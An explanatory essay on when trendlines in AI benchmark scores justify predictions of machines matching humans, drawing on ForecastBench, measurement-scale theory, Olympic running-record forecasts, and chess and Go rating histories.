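# When trendlines in test scores justify predictions about machine and human intelligence

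## What a capability trendline is and what it has to show

A capability trendline is a curve fitted to the past test scores of AI systems and extended into the future, usually to estimate when AI will match or pass people at something. Most scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

One such forecast appeared in October 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. It uses results from ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI models give probabilities for future events, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions. It also adjusts for how hard the questions were. Lower scores are better; perfect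 prediction scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a straight line through their scores reached the superforecasters' level in November 2026 (95% confidence interval: December 2025 to January 2028).

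The forecast has held up rather well. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That was about four months before the forecast's central date and well inside its interval. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, rejected the comparison in a reply titled *Not So Fast*.

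Both organisations had the same scores in front of them. They could still disagree, because getting from "the line reaches 0.081" to "AI forecasts as well as the best humans" takes four claims, and each can be false while the other three are true:

1. The curve describes the past scores, and does so better than other curves would.
2. Whatever produced the past improvement will carry on until the crossing.
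3. The score tracks the capability, meaning what the system can do in general and not only on this test.
4. The human reference, which is the human performance that the machine's score is compared with, lies on the same scale, and the forecaster knows whether it is moving too.

### Linear, exponential and logistic curves

Forecasters mostly choose among three curves. A linear trend adds the same amount in each period:

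S(t) = a + bt

An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor in each period. If D is the doubling time, the time the score takes to double, then

S(t) = a × 2^(t/D)

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out like an exponential, runs nearly straight for a while and levels off at a limit L:

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the date at which the score reaches half of L, and k sets how steep the climb is.

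The three can be very hard to tell apart early on. In the invented example below, a test has results for years 0 to 3, and the later rows are extrapolated.

| Year t | Linear: 20 + 4t | Exponential: 20.5 × 1.16^t | Logistic: 60 / (1 + e^(−0.27(t − 2.5))) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 23.8 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| 3 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 6 | 44.0 | 49.9 | 43.2 |
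| 10 | 60.0 | 90.4 | 53.0 |
| 15 | 80.0 | 189.9 | 58.0 |

The exponential and logistic curves never differ by more than half a point over the first four years, but by year 15 the exponential is more than three times the logistic. A measurement error of one point would hide the early differences, and published scores often come without any estimate of that error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

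Choosing a curve requires evidence beyond a good fit, such as knowledge of how the score works. For example, a percentage score cannot exceed 100, so it cannot keep rising along a straight line or an exponential curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that benchmark scores follow a roughly S-shaped path, both over time and as developers use more computing power.

A good fit also doesn't show why the process would continue. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that trend extrapolation rests on observable data and has a reasonable record in neighbouring fields, as with Moore's law for computer chips. Their main reservation is that the method assumes continuity, so it cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. A forecast has better support when the trend has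 a known cause that is still operating. For instance, the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and a forecaster can check whether that growth continues. Bastani and colleagues had no comparable argument for their trendline, and warned that the last stretch before expert level might be the hardest.

A short series of scores can mislead even about the direction of a trend. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of AI forecasting bots against a team of professional human forecasters. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.03 in the first two quarters of 2025. A straight line through those four scores falls by 3.5 points a quarter, which would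 have put the bots at −30 or lower by spring 2026. They scored −1.25 that spring and −0.26 in the summer. Four points are too few to tell whether the early decline was mostly noise or the bots really did slip and then improved abruptly.

### What the numbers on the axis mean

Even if the curve fits and the process continues, what has grown "linearly" or "exponentially" depends on the type of scale. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by how freely one can relabel the numbers without losing information.

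An ordinal scale, such as the one used for the hardness of minerals, records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C, and each is a rise of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the ratio between the two numbers changes when they are converted to 68°F and 50°F. A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. Length, duration and temperature in kelvins are all measured on ratio scales. In kelvins, going from 10°C to 20°C is an increase of about 3.5%.

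Exam marks belong to two types of scale at once. As a count of right answers, they form a ratio scale, so a pupil with 60 marks has one and a half times as many as a pupil with 40. As a measure of how much history a pupil knows, they form a much weaker scale. If the examiner adds twenty questions that everyone can answer, the two pupils have 80 and 60, and the ratio drops to one and a third although their knowledge hasn't changed. If the examiner then replaces some moderately difficult questions with hard ones, the gap between their marks changes too. Only their ranking is fairly safe from such changes. Stevens likewise classed intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones. He did not want to forbid averages on such scales, since they are often useful in practice, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

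Different claims about a trend need different scales. "System A has overtaken system B" needs only order. "Progress is steady" needs equal intervals, since otherwise this year's ten points and last year's ten points may be different amounts of progress. "Ability doubles every year" also needs a true zero, which is why Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that AI testing should aim for ratio scales, and rates the demands of each task from 0 (no demand) upwards. However, the ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the steps between them may not be equal even if they are described that way.

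Relabelling can also change the shape of a trend. Suppose successive versions of an AI system complete tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes. The trend is exponential when plotted in minutes, but linear when plotted as the number of doublings (0, 1, 2, 3, 4). If task length is S(t) = a × 2^(t/D), then log₂ S(t) = log₂ a + t/D, which is linear in t. Graphs of AI progress often use such a logarithmic axis, including the graph of task lengths by the evaluation group METR. The plots in minutes and in doublings both record the data accurately, but neither shows whether the last version has sixteen times the ability of the first or is four steps better, because minutes are a ratio scale for time and nobody has shown that they are one for ability. Perrier (2025) goes further in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that what counts as AI capability depends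 on the measuring operations and scales that people choose.

Applying the same order-preserving change of scale to machine and human scores doesn't affect which is ahead, so the dates of actual crossings stay the same. Predicted crossing dates can move, because a line that is straight on one scale can bend on another. The ForecastBench figures give a sense of the size of the effect. A straight line through just the two scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 reaches 0.081 about 15 months after GPT-4.5's release. If the error instead shrinks by a constant percentage each month, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, the same two scores give between 19 and 20 months. (The published date of November 2026 comes from a fit to the whole series of leading models.) The gap here was small and the choice of axis moved the date by only a few months, but the choice matters more when the line has to be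 extended further.

### Whether the score stands for the capability

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the trait it is named after. Bean and colleagues apply the idea to AI by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A benchmark can lose validity if the task poorly represents the phenomenon or the metric poorly measures success on the task. For instance, exams taken without a calculator use convenient numbers, so a model that succeeds on them may not succeed with inconvenient ones. Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

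*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) compares several accounts, from the philosophy of psychology, of what makes a test valid. The nomological account starts with a theory of how the trait relates to other traits, and the test is valid if its scores correlate with other measures as the theory predicts. In the inferential account, due to Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score with a particular interpretation and use. A trendline is a demanding use because the link between score and capability has to hold for future systems as well as for those already tested.

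The link between scores and forecasting ability was noticeably weaker on ForecastBench. Half of the questions came from prediction platforms, and in the main results the models could see the current market forecast. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and on 26 of 122 questions they were identical. Because markets are accurate, copying them earns a good score. When Bastani and colleagues withheld the market forecasts, the models' rate of improvement on these questions was 0.036 a year instead of 0.015. It is unclear which of these rates reflects improvement in forecasting ability.

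Good Judgment complained that the July announcement left the copying problem open. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), from earlier in 2026, provides some evidence on it. Cassi AI, the start-up whose system later topped the July ranking, had added a step in which the system compares its forecast with the market price and reconsiders if the two are far apart. That step improved the score by nearly 0.01, about half of the original gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants an accurate probability, since a person can look up a price too, but the score overstates how useful the system is to someone who needs judgement on questions that no market covers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but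 treats their performance on other kinds of question as unknown.

### Which humans, and measured when

The date when a trendline shows AI matching humans depends on which humans are used for comparison. In autumn 2024, the general public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench, ahead of every AI model. A year later it ranked 22nd. So by October 2025, AI had already matched ordinary people at forecasting but was about a year away from matching superforecasters.

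The choice of curve also matters more when the reference score is higher. In the invented table above, all three curves reach a score of 30 after about two and a half years. The exponential curve reaches 50 after 6.0 years, the linear one after 7.5 and the logistic one after 8.5. The exponential curve reaches a record holder's score of 65 after 7.8 years and the linear one after 11.3, but the logistic one never reaches it.

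Definitions of human-level AI vary in this way. Among those Sarma and colleagues collect, one requires systems to do most jobs as well as a typical person, and another requires them to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object to any single reference point, whether the average person or an expert. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70% and the AI models they cite score 85 to 88%, but those scores provide little evidence about people in general or the best specialists. They propose instead to rate each task on a logarithmic scale by the share of the world's people who could do it, so that (with base 10) level 1 means one person in ten and level 2 means one in a hundred. Researchers have rarely tested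 a sample of the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that have been tested, and the scale's accuracy depends on those estimates.

Even the comparison with "superforecasters" is disputed. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How well can large language models predict the future* thought it unfair to the machines, because it set one AI model against the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. Good Judgment thinks it unfair to the humans, because they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise in teams. The company has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes its other complaint, that the human forecasts date from 2024. The newest models and the human forecasters have no questions in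 common, so they are compared indirectly, through intermediate models, and the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

The Metaculus contest measures its human baseline again each season, and its results also suggest that bots and humans are nearly equal. In the summer, the bot team scored 0.26 points per question lower than the human team, a difference that was far from statistically significant. But when Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

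The first cases are running, chess and Go because hardly anyone disputes what a finishing time or a won game measures, and we can look up whether the trendlines continued and whether the predicted crossings happened.

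## Running records: two human trendlines that were predicted to cross

Running times form a ratio scale, and the men's records go back about a century. Researchers writing in *Nature* twice extended the men's and women's records in straight lines and concluded that the fastest women would catch up with the fastest men.

The first prediction came from two physiologists, Whipp and Ward (1992). Their paper, *Will women soon outrun men?*, converted world records into average speeds and fitted a straight line for each event from the 200 m to the marathon. In events up to 10,000 m, men's speeds had risen by 5.69 to 7.57 metres per minute each decade. Women's speeds had risen roughly twice as fast, by 14.04 to 17.86, in events up to 1,500 m, but they had too little data on women at 5,000 and 10,000 m. In the marathon, men had gained 9.18 metres per minute each decade and women 37.75. When extended,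 the men's and women's lines crossed in the first half of the twenty-first century for the shorter events and in 1998 for the marathon, at a time of 2:01:59.

Whipp and Ward knew that this sounded unlikely. They mentioned "potential pitfalls", noted that none of the women then holding these records could have met the men's qualifying standard for the 1992 Olympics, and left open whether the improvement would start to slow. They had no explanation for why women's records were improving so fast, and ended by asking physiologists for one.

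By the end of 1998, the women's marathon record was 2:20:47 and the men's was 2:06:05. The men's record didn't drop below 2:01:59 until 2018. When W. H. Cherry revisited the forecast in University of Waterloo course notes in December 2020, women's records in the five events were still 10 to 12% slower than men's. Sabastian Sawe has since run 1:59:30 in London, according to World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026), and the women's record is 2:09:56, 8.7% slower. Its holder, Ruth Chepngetich, received a three-year doping ban in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia: Assefa Just Misses Women's World Record At Berlin Marathon* (2026), but the record stands. The separate record for women-only races, which have no male pacemakers, is 2:15:41, or 13.5% slower than Sawe's time.

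The marathon forecast was already wrong when *Nature* published the letter in January 1992. Traced back from the crossing point at 37.75 metres per minute a decade, the women's line gives a time of about 2:10:30 for that month, but the real record was 2:21:06 and had stood since 1985. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, objects that Whipp and Ward ignored this plateau, and blames researcher bias for most such errors in the field. The explanation here may be more innocent, since a stall of a few years hardly shows up in data taken decade by decade.

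### The 2156 Olympics

Twelve years later, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004) made the second forecast in *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*. They fitted straight lines to the winning times in Olympic 100 m finals, starting the women's series in 1928, when women first ran the event at the Games (Scientific American). The two lines accounted for 79% and 88% of the variance in the times, and more complicated curves did not fit significantly better. The extended lines cross just before the 2156 Olympics, where the winning times would be 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men. The 95% confidence interval for the crossing runs from 2064 to 2788.

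Tatem and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis left out timing accuracy, environmental conditions, national boycotts and "legal and illegal stimulants", but defended it by arguing that the lines left little variance unexplained. According to HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters -- Maybe* (2004), Tatem conceded that it was a back-of-the-envelope exercise. Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a case study in misleading statistics, suggests that the paper was a tongue-in-cheek comment on the dangers of extrapolation. Whether or not it was meant seriously, people seriously use the same method for AI scores, and the paper's predictions are now old enough to check.

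### The formula for a crossing date

Suppose women's times follow W(t) = W₀ − wt and men's follow M(t) = M₀ − mt, where t is the number of years from now and w and m are the yearly improvements. The times are equal when

t = (W₀ − M₀) / (w − m)

The number of years until the lines cross equals today's gap divided by the difference in slopes. The trendlines of Tatem and colleagues are at 10.57 seconds for women and 9.73 for men in 2008, a gap of 0.84 seconds. Their values for 2008 and 2156 imply that women's times fall by 0.0168 seconds a year and men's by 0.0110, a difference of 0.0058. Dividing 0.84 by 0.0058 gives about 145 years, so the lines would cross in about 2153.

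The interval is so wide because the denominator is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. In the table below, the gap stays at 0.84 seconds and only the difference in slopes changes.

| Difference in slopes (seconds per year) | Years until the lines cross | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0098 | 86 | 2094 |
| 0.0058 | 145 | 2153 |
| 0.0018 | 467 | 2475 |
| 0 | never | never |

Adding 0.004 to the difference brings the crossing forward by about 60 years, while subtracting 0.004 delays it by more than 300, so the published interval extends much further after the central estimate than before it. With the gap held fixed, a crossing in 2788 needs a difference of about 0.0011. This departs from the central estimate by less than two hundredths of a second per Olympiad, far less than the normal variation between one final and the next.

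The predicted crossing date also depends on the choice of unit. Rohrer points out that the two *Nature* forecasts contradict each other, because Whipp and Ward assumed that speed improves linearly and Tatem and colleagues assumed that time does. Speed is distance divided by time, so both assumptions cannot be true. As a rough illustration, converting the 2004 lines to speeds at 2008 gives 9.46 metres per second for women and 10.28 for men, with yearly gains of 0.0151 and 0.0116. If those gains stay constant, the lines cross in about 2247, more than ninety years later than with constant gains in time. Seconds and metres per second are both ratio scales, so having a ratio scale doesn't determine which quantity will change linearly.

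### Beijing and Paris

Tatem and colleagues forecast the winning times for the Beijing Games, with margins of 0.232 seconds for women and 0.144 for men. Both actual times, as given in The Conversation, fell within those margins, though the women's only just did. The Paris rows extend the same two lines by another sixteen years.

| Final | Time on the 2004 line | Actual winning time | Difference |
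|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008, women | 10.57 | 10.78 | +0.21 |
| Beijing 2008, men | 9.73 | 9.69 | −0.04 |
| Paris 2024, women | 10.30 | 10.72 | +0.42 |
| Paris 2024, men | 9.55 | 9.79 | +0.24 |

The forecast succeeded in Beijing, but the test was easy. Between 2004 and 2008, the women's line falls by only 0.07 seconds and the men's by 0.04, much less than the margins for 2008. A prediction that both lines would go flat in 2004 would also have passed. So would a prediction that the gap would never close, because four years of the supposed trend narrow it by just 0.02 seconds. At these slopes, predictions of continued improvement and of no further improvement take 13 or 14 years to differ by more than those margins.

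The later Games were therefore a better test. Calling Bullshit added the three finals from 2008 to 2016 and fitted the lines again. All the new times lay within the original confidence bands, and the men's line hardly changed. But the women's times were well above their line, so the new fit was flatter and moved the predicted crossing more than eighty years later.

In Paris both winners were slower than the lines predicted, by more than one and a half times the margins for 2008 (the margins for 2024 would be somewhat wider). Between Beijing and Paris, the women's winning time improved by 0.06 seconds instead of the predicted 0.27, and the men's got slower.

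The gap between the two champions was smaller in Paris (0.93 seconds) than in Beijing (1.09 seconds). Lines through only those two Games would cross in 2117, even earlier than Tatem and colleagues predicted. That early date mostly reflects how fast Usain Bolt was in 2008, and it supports Rohrer's complaint about the data. One ten-second race every four years is a very small sample, and world records or results from many competitions would have been more reliable. The ten best times of every year, for instance, would give forty times as many data points.

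Other critics objected to the use of a straight line. A high school biology class in College Station, Texas, wrote that Tatem and colleagues had extrapolated several centuries ahead from about a century of data, without any model of how records change. Kenneth Rice pointed out in a letter, which Calling Bullshit quotes, that the same method predicts a winning time below zero seconds in about 2636. (The women's line reaches zero around then, since 10.57 / 0.0168 is about 628 years.) Calling Bullshit also extended the men's line back to the first ancient Olympics in 776 BC and got a winning time of about 40 seconds, which is the pace of a brisk walk.

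These absurdities prove that the lines must bend eventually, but not when. A time of 8.1 seconds in 2156 is hard to believe, but it isn't impossible like a negative time. Two curves that flatten out, as logistic curves do, can still cross if they have different limits. Judging whether women were going to overtake men requires looking at the gap between their times and at what had been closing it.

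### A slope with a temporary cause

Thibault, Guillaume and colleagues (2010), in *Women and Men in Sport Performance*, measured the gap between men's and women's world records in 82 events, including running, jumping, swimming, speed skating, cycling and weightlifting. For most events they fitted two straight lines to the gap, one for the earlier years and one for the later years, and tried every possible date for the break between them. The gap narrowed quickly until about 1983, then stabilized at an average of 10.0%. In running it fell from 30.0% in 1922 to 10.7% in the mid-1980s. The pattern was nearly the same for the ten best men and women of each year, a much larger sample than the record holders, with a break in 1982 and a stable gap of 11.7%.

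A straight line through the gaps of 30.0% in 1922 and 10.7% in 1985 reaches zero in about 2020, so in the early 1980s Whipp and Ward's forecast for the shorter races would have looked reasonable on these data too. Instead, the gap stayed about the same. By Rohrer's count, it averaged 10.2% across the Olympic running events in January 1990 and 11.2% in January 2024, or 10.7% including women's marathon records set with male pacemakers.

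Women had improved so much faster in the marathon until then largely because organisers had previously kept them out. The Boston Marathon officially admitted women only in 1972, as *Do women reduce the gap to men in ultra-marathon running?* recounts. *The gender difference in distance running performance has plateaued* adds that the sport's international federation had only just sanctioned the women's marathon in 1980. The women's field then deepened quickly until 1984. From the mid-1980s, the hundredth-best woman improved no faster than the hundredth-best man.

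Across sports, Thibault and colleagues point to training methods that women adopted from men after 1950, better medical care and nutrition, more events open to women, and heavy investment by the Eastern bloc. East Germany and the Soviet Union together produced almost 64% of women's world records between 1970 and 1989. Doping probably contributed too. Seiler, De Koning and Foster (2007), in *The fall and rise of the gender difference*, found that the gap in elite sprinting (on foot, in water and on ice) grew from 10.3% in 1976–1988 to 11.5% in 2000–2005, while drug testing improved greatly. Tatem and colleagues had considered doping and saw no evidence for it in the Olympic 100 m times, but with only one winner per Games they could easily have missed it.

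Access to events, coaching and money seems to have mattered more than the number of women competing, though it is harder to say how much the numbers mattered. Tatem and colleagues cited the argument that the gap could keep closing because most of the world's women had never had the chance to compete. That would have been a good reason to extend the line, because the cause of the narrowing would still have been operating. However, Thibault and colleagues found that the big rise in the number of women at the Olympics came in the 1980s, when the gap was already stabilising, and had no measurable effect on it.

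The fitted lines could not show that most of these causes were one-time changes, such as a federation opening an event to women or coaches passing on a backlog of existing training methods. During such changes, women's times improve both because women are catching up on what men already had and because of whatever is making everyone faster. When the catching up ends, only the shared improvement remains. The difference in slopes then falls towards zero, and the predicted crossing date moves later without limit, however small the gap has become.

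To foresee this, a forecaster had to look at the history of the sport. In 1992, a forecaster could have asked which of women marathon runners' gains since 1972 could be repeated, and could have noticed that their record hadn't moved in almost seven years. Neither the units nor the fit showed a problem, because seconds are about as good a unit as a forecaster can get, and a transition that takes fifty years can produce fifty years of data close to a straight line.

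## Chess and Go ratings: one trend that held and one that broke

The gap between men's and women's running records stopped narrowing once the factors narrowing it ran out. Faster computers drove improvement in chess programs for longer, and in 1997 a program beat the world champion, three years later than one forecaster had predicted from a graph of ratings. Go programs also improved steadily for some years, until AlphaGo far surpassed the others in 2015 and 2016.

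### What an Elo rating measures

Chess federations rate players by a system that Arpad Elo designed. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A leads by 200 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or 0.316, and E is 1/1.316 = 0.76. A should therefore collect about 76 points in 100 games, and if no games are drawn, A has a 76% chance of winning each one. Players who score more than the formula predicts gain rating points, and those who score less lose them.

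A's odds against B are E/(1 − E) = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400), so every additional 400 points multiplies A's odds by ten, whether the players are beginners or masters. A difference in exam marks has no such fixed meaning. The zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so a player rated 2800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1400. Epoch's capabilities index uses a closely related model, with benchmarks in place of opponents.

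In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten points out that one could equally well use "ExpElo", the exponential of the Elo rating, and predict results from ratios instead of differences. Linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in ExpElo. Felten prefers Elo because chess officials chose it and because the US federation's skill classes are each 200 points wide, but both reasons rest on convention.

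Rating differences become harder to interpret near perfect play, because players who make no mistakes draw. Regan derives a rating ceiling from this in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Suppose a chess program can draw half its games against any opponent, even a perfect one, and loses the rest. The perfect opponent then scores 0.75 per game, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points. No one can therefore earn a rating more than 191 points above the program's by playing it. Even a large reduction in errors adds few points close to the ceiling.

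Felten used a similar argument in January 2018 to forecast that chess ratings would level off within a few years. Stockfish, the best conventional engine, was then rated about 3400, and perfect play was estimated at about 3600. In 2026, TechSpot put Stockfish at around 3653. At the historical rate of 50 points a year, it would have reached about 3800, so progress seems to have slowed but not stopped. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* also puts the ceiling higher, near 4000.

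These comparisons assume that a rating point is worth the same in 2018 and 2026, which is doubtful when engines play only other engines. Such games don't connect with the human rating system, as Regan notes, and all the engines' ratings can drift together. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that all the top engines on one list lost about 200 points at the start of 2012. The older programs still existed, so the list's keepers had presumably changed their method. Stockfish's rating is 771 points above the highest rating of Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. By the formula, Carlsen would score about 1.2 points in 100 games against it. There are few games to check this against, since Regan counts only a few hundred in all the notable matches between humans and computers over 40 years.

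### Why chess ratings rose in a straight line

The table gives approximate ratings at the time of each milestone, mostly from *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) and from Regan.

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | 1500 (average tournament player) |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x | 2000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 (master) |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2400 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 (grandmaster) |
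| 1997 | Deep Blue | beat Garry Kasparov, whose highest rating was 2851 |

Chess programs gained about 1,350 rating points in the 31 years it took to get from MacHack-6 to Kasparov's level, or 44 a year. L. Stephen Coles similarly calculated in 1994 that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960, and Grace found a fairly smooth 50 a year between 1985 and 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps between 1984 and 2018 in the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests engines against each other. The only notable jump was in 2008, when a much stronger engine and faster test computers arrived on the list together and ratings rose by about four years' worth of normal progress.

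The line was straight because computing speed grew exponentially and each doubling added about the same number of Elo points. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and replies, and searching one ply (one move by one player) deeper means examining about six times as many positions. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of the program Belle against each other at different search depths and found that each extra ply added about 200 points. A sixfold increase in speed is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling should add 200/2.6, or about 77 points. If speed doubles every two years, the rating should rise by 38 or 39 points a year, which is about the slope that Coles observed.

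That agreement was partly luck. Thompson's later experiments showed smaller gains beyond seven plies, and *the new chess world champion* (2014) reports that the estimated gain per doubling had fallen from 50 points to about 30 in ten years. Better software made up for the loss. Regan describes an experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times faster.

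Meanwhile the best human rating rose only about 2 points a year, from Bobby Fischer's 2785 in 1972 to Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. This made the date of the crossing much easier to predict than in the Olympic 100 m, where the two slopes were nearly equal. In 1983, Belle was about 600 points behind the best humans. By the same formula as for the sprinters, the lines would cross after 16 years if programs gained 40 points a year and humans 2, and after 12 or 13 if programs gained 50. An error of 10 points a year in the programs' slope therefore moved the predicted date by only about three years.

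### Forecasts of a computer champion

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the first famous forecast without a trendline, predicting in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Norvig, 2011, *The Machine Age*). In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet, conceding 1.5 points out of 6 to the program Chess 4.7, and lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989. A line rising 40 points a year from MacHack-6's rating of 1500 in 1966 reaches Levy's 2380 in 1988, ten years after the bet's deadline. By that measure the bet was safe, though nobody knew the slope in 1968.

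Levy later made one of the best forecasts and one of the worst. A newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993), reports both from a book Levy wrote with Monty Newborn. In 1986, Levy extended the trend in programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and predicted that they would reach world-champion level in 1994. At the 1989 computer championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave their own estimates, and Levy's was 2014.

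| Made in | Forecaster | Method | Date of computer champion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | Judgement | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| 1986 | Levy | Ratings extended over time | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | 43 experts (average) | Judgement | 2005 | 8 years late |
| 1989 | Levy | Judgement | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | Computing speed and planned improvements | "perhaps as soon as 1992" | 5 years early |
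| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | Judgement | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

The average excludes those who answered "never". Hyatt, who wrote the former champion program Cray Blitz, had given 2000 as the date in 1989, but he changed it after years of work on one problem, which was how to evaluate a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way and no friendly pawns beside it. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes becomes a liability, and Cray Blitz couldn't distinguish the two cases. The problem was hard, but its difficulty was a poor guide to the date, as Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later, in 1997.

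Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought and later Deep Blue, based their rating forecast on search speed. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second, and its successor was to examine a billion, about 1,300 times as many. Each extra ply multiplies the positions to examine by about six, so the added speed would let the machine search four plies deeper (6⁴ = 1,296). At 200 points per ply, its rating would rise from about 2600 to 3400.

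In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Horgan asked in 1996 what had gone wrong. The project's manager replied that the work had taken longer than expected. Murray Campbell, also on the team, objected that they had only described what would happen if the trend continued. Delay explains only part of the error. The 1996 machine examined about 100 million positions a second, for which the same rule gives a rating of about 3150, but it lost 4–2 to Kasparov. Scoring a third of the points corresponds to a rating 120 points below the opponent's, or roughly 2700. Each ply was evidently worth much less than 200 points by then, as Thompson's later experiments had suggested.

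Also in 1990, Hans Berliner's team, which built Hitech, played versions of the program against each other and reached the opposite conclusion, writing that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". Deep Blue's victory didn't strictly refute them, because it had both deeper search and more chess knowledge, but anyone who took their conclusion as a forecast of slow progress was wrong.

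Levy's graph did better than the experts' judgement, and somewhat better than the calculation from speed. A trend in ratings over time already includes the effects of late projects, diminishing returns and improvements in software, while a forecaster who starts from one cause has to get each of these right. But extending the trend means assuming that people will keep putting in effort and money at a similar rate, which didn't happen in Go.

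### Go before AlphaGo

Go programs date back to 1968, but the search method that worked in chess failed in Go. According to *The Curve of Capability*, programmers in the 1990s relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some of their programs played no better on a faster computer. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recounts that in 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap.

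After 2006, a method called Monte Carlo tree search let Go programs make better use of computing power. The program plays out many games at random from the current position and concentrates on the moves that win most often. Each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank as programs got stronger. On the KGS Go server, the program Zen gained close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013 (a dan is one amateur rank, worth about one handicap stone). Grace found about the same rate in other records.

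*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) collects several forecasts from this period. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years. Progress on KGS then slowed, so extending the trend in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Around that time Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, thought a win over a top professional was about ten years away. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, said it would take five years at most.

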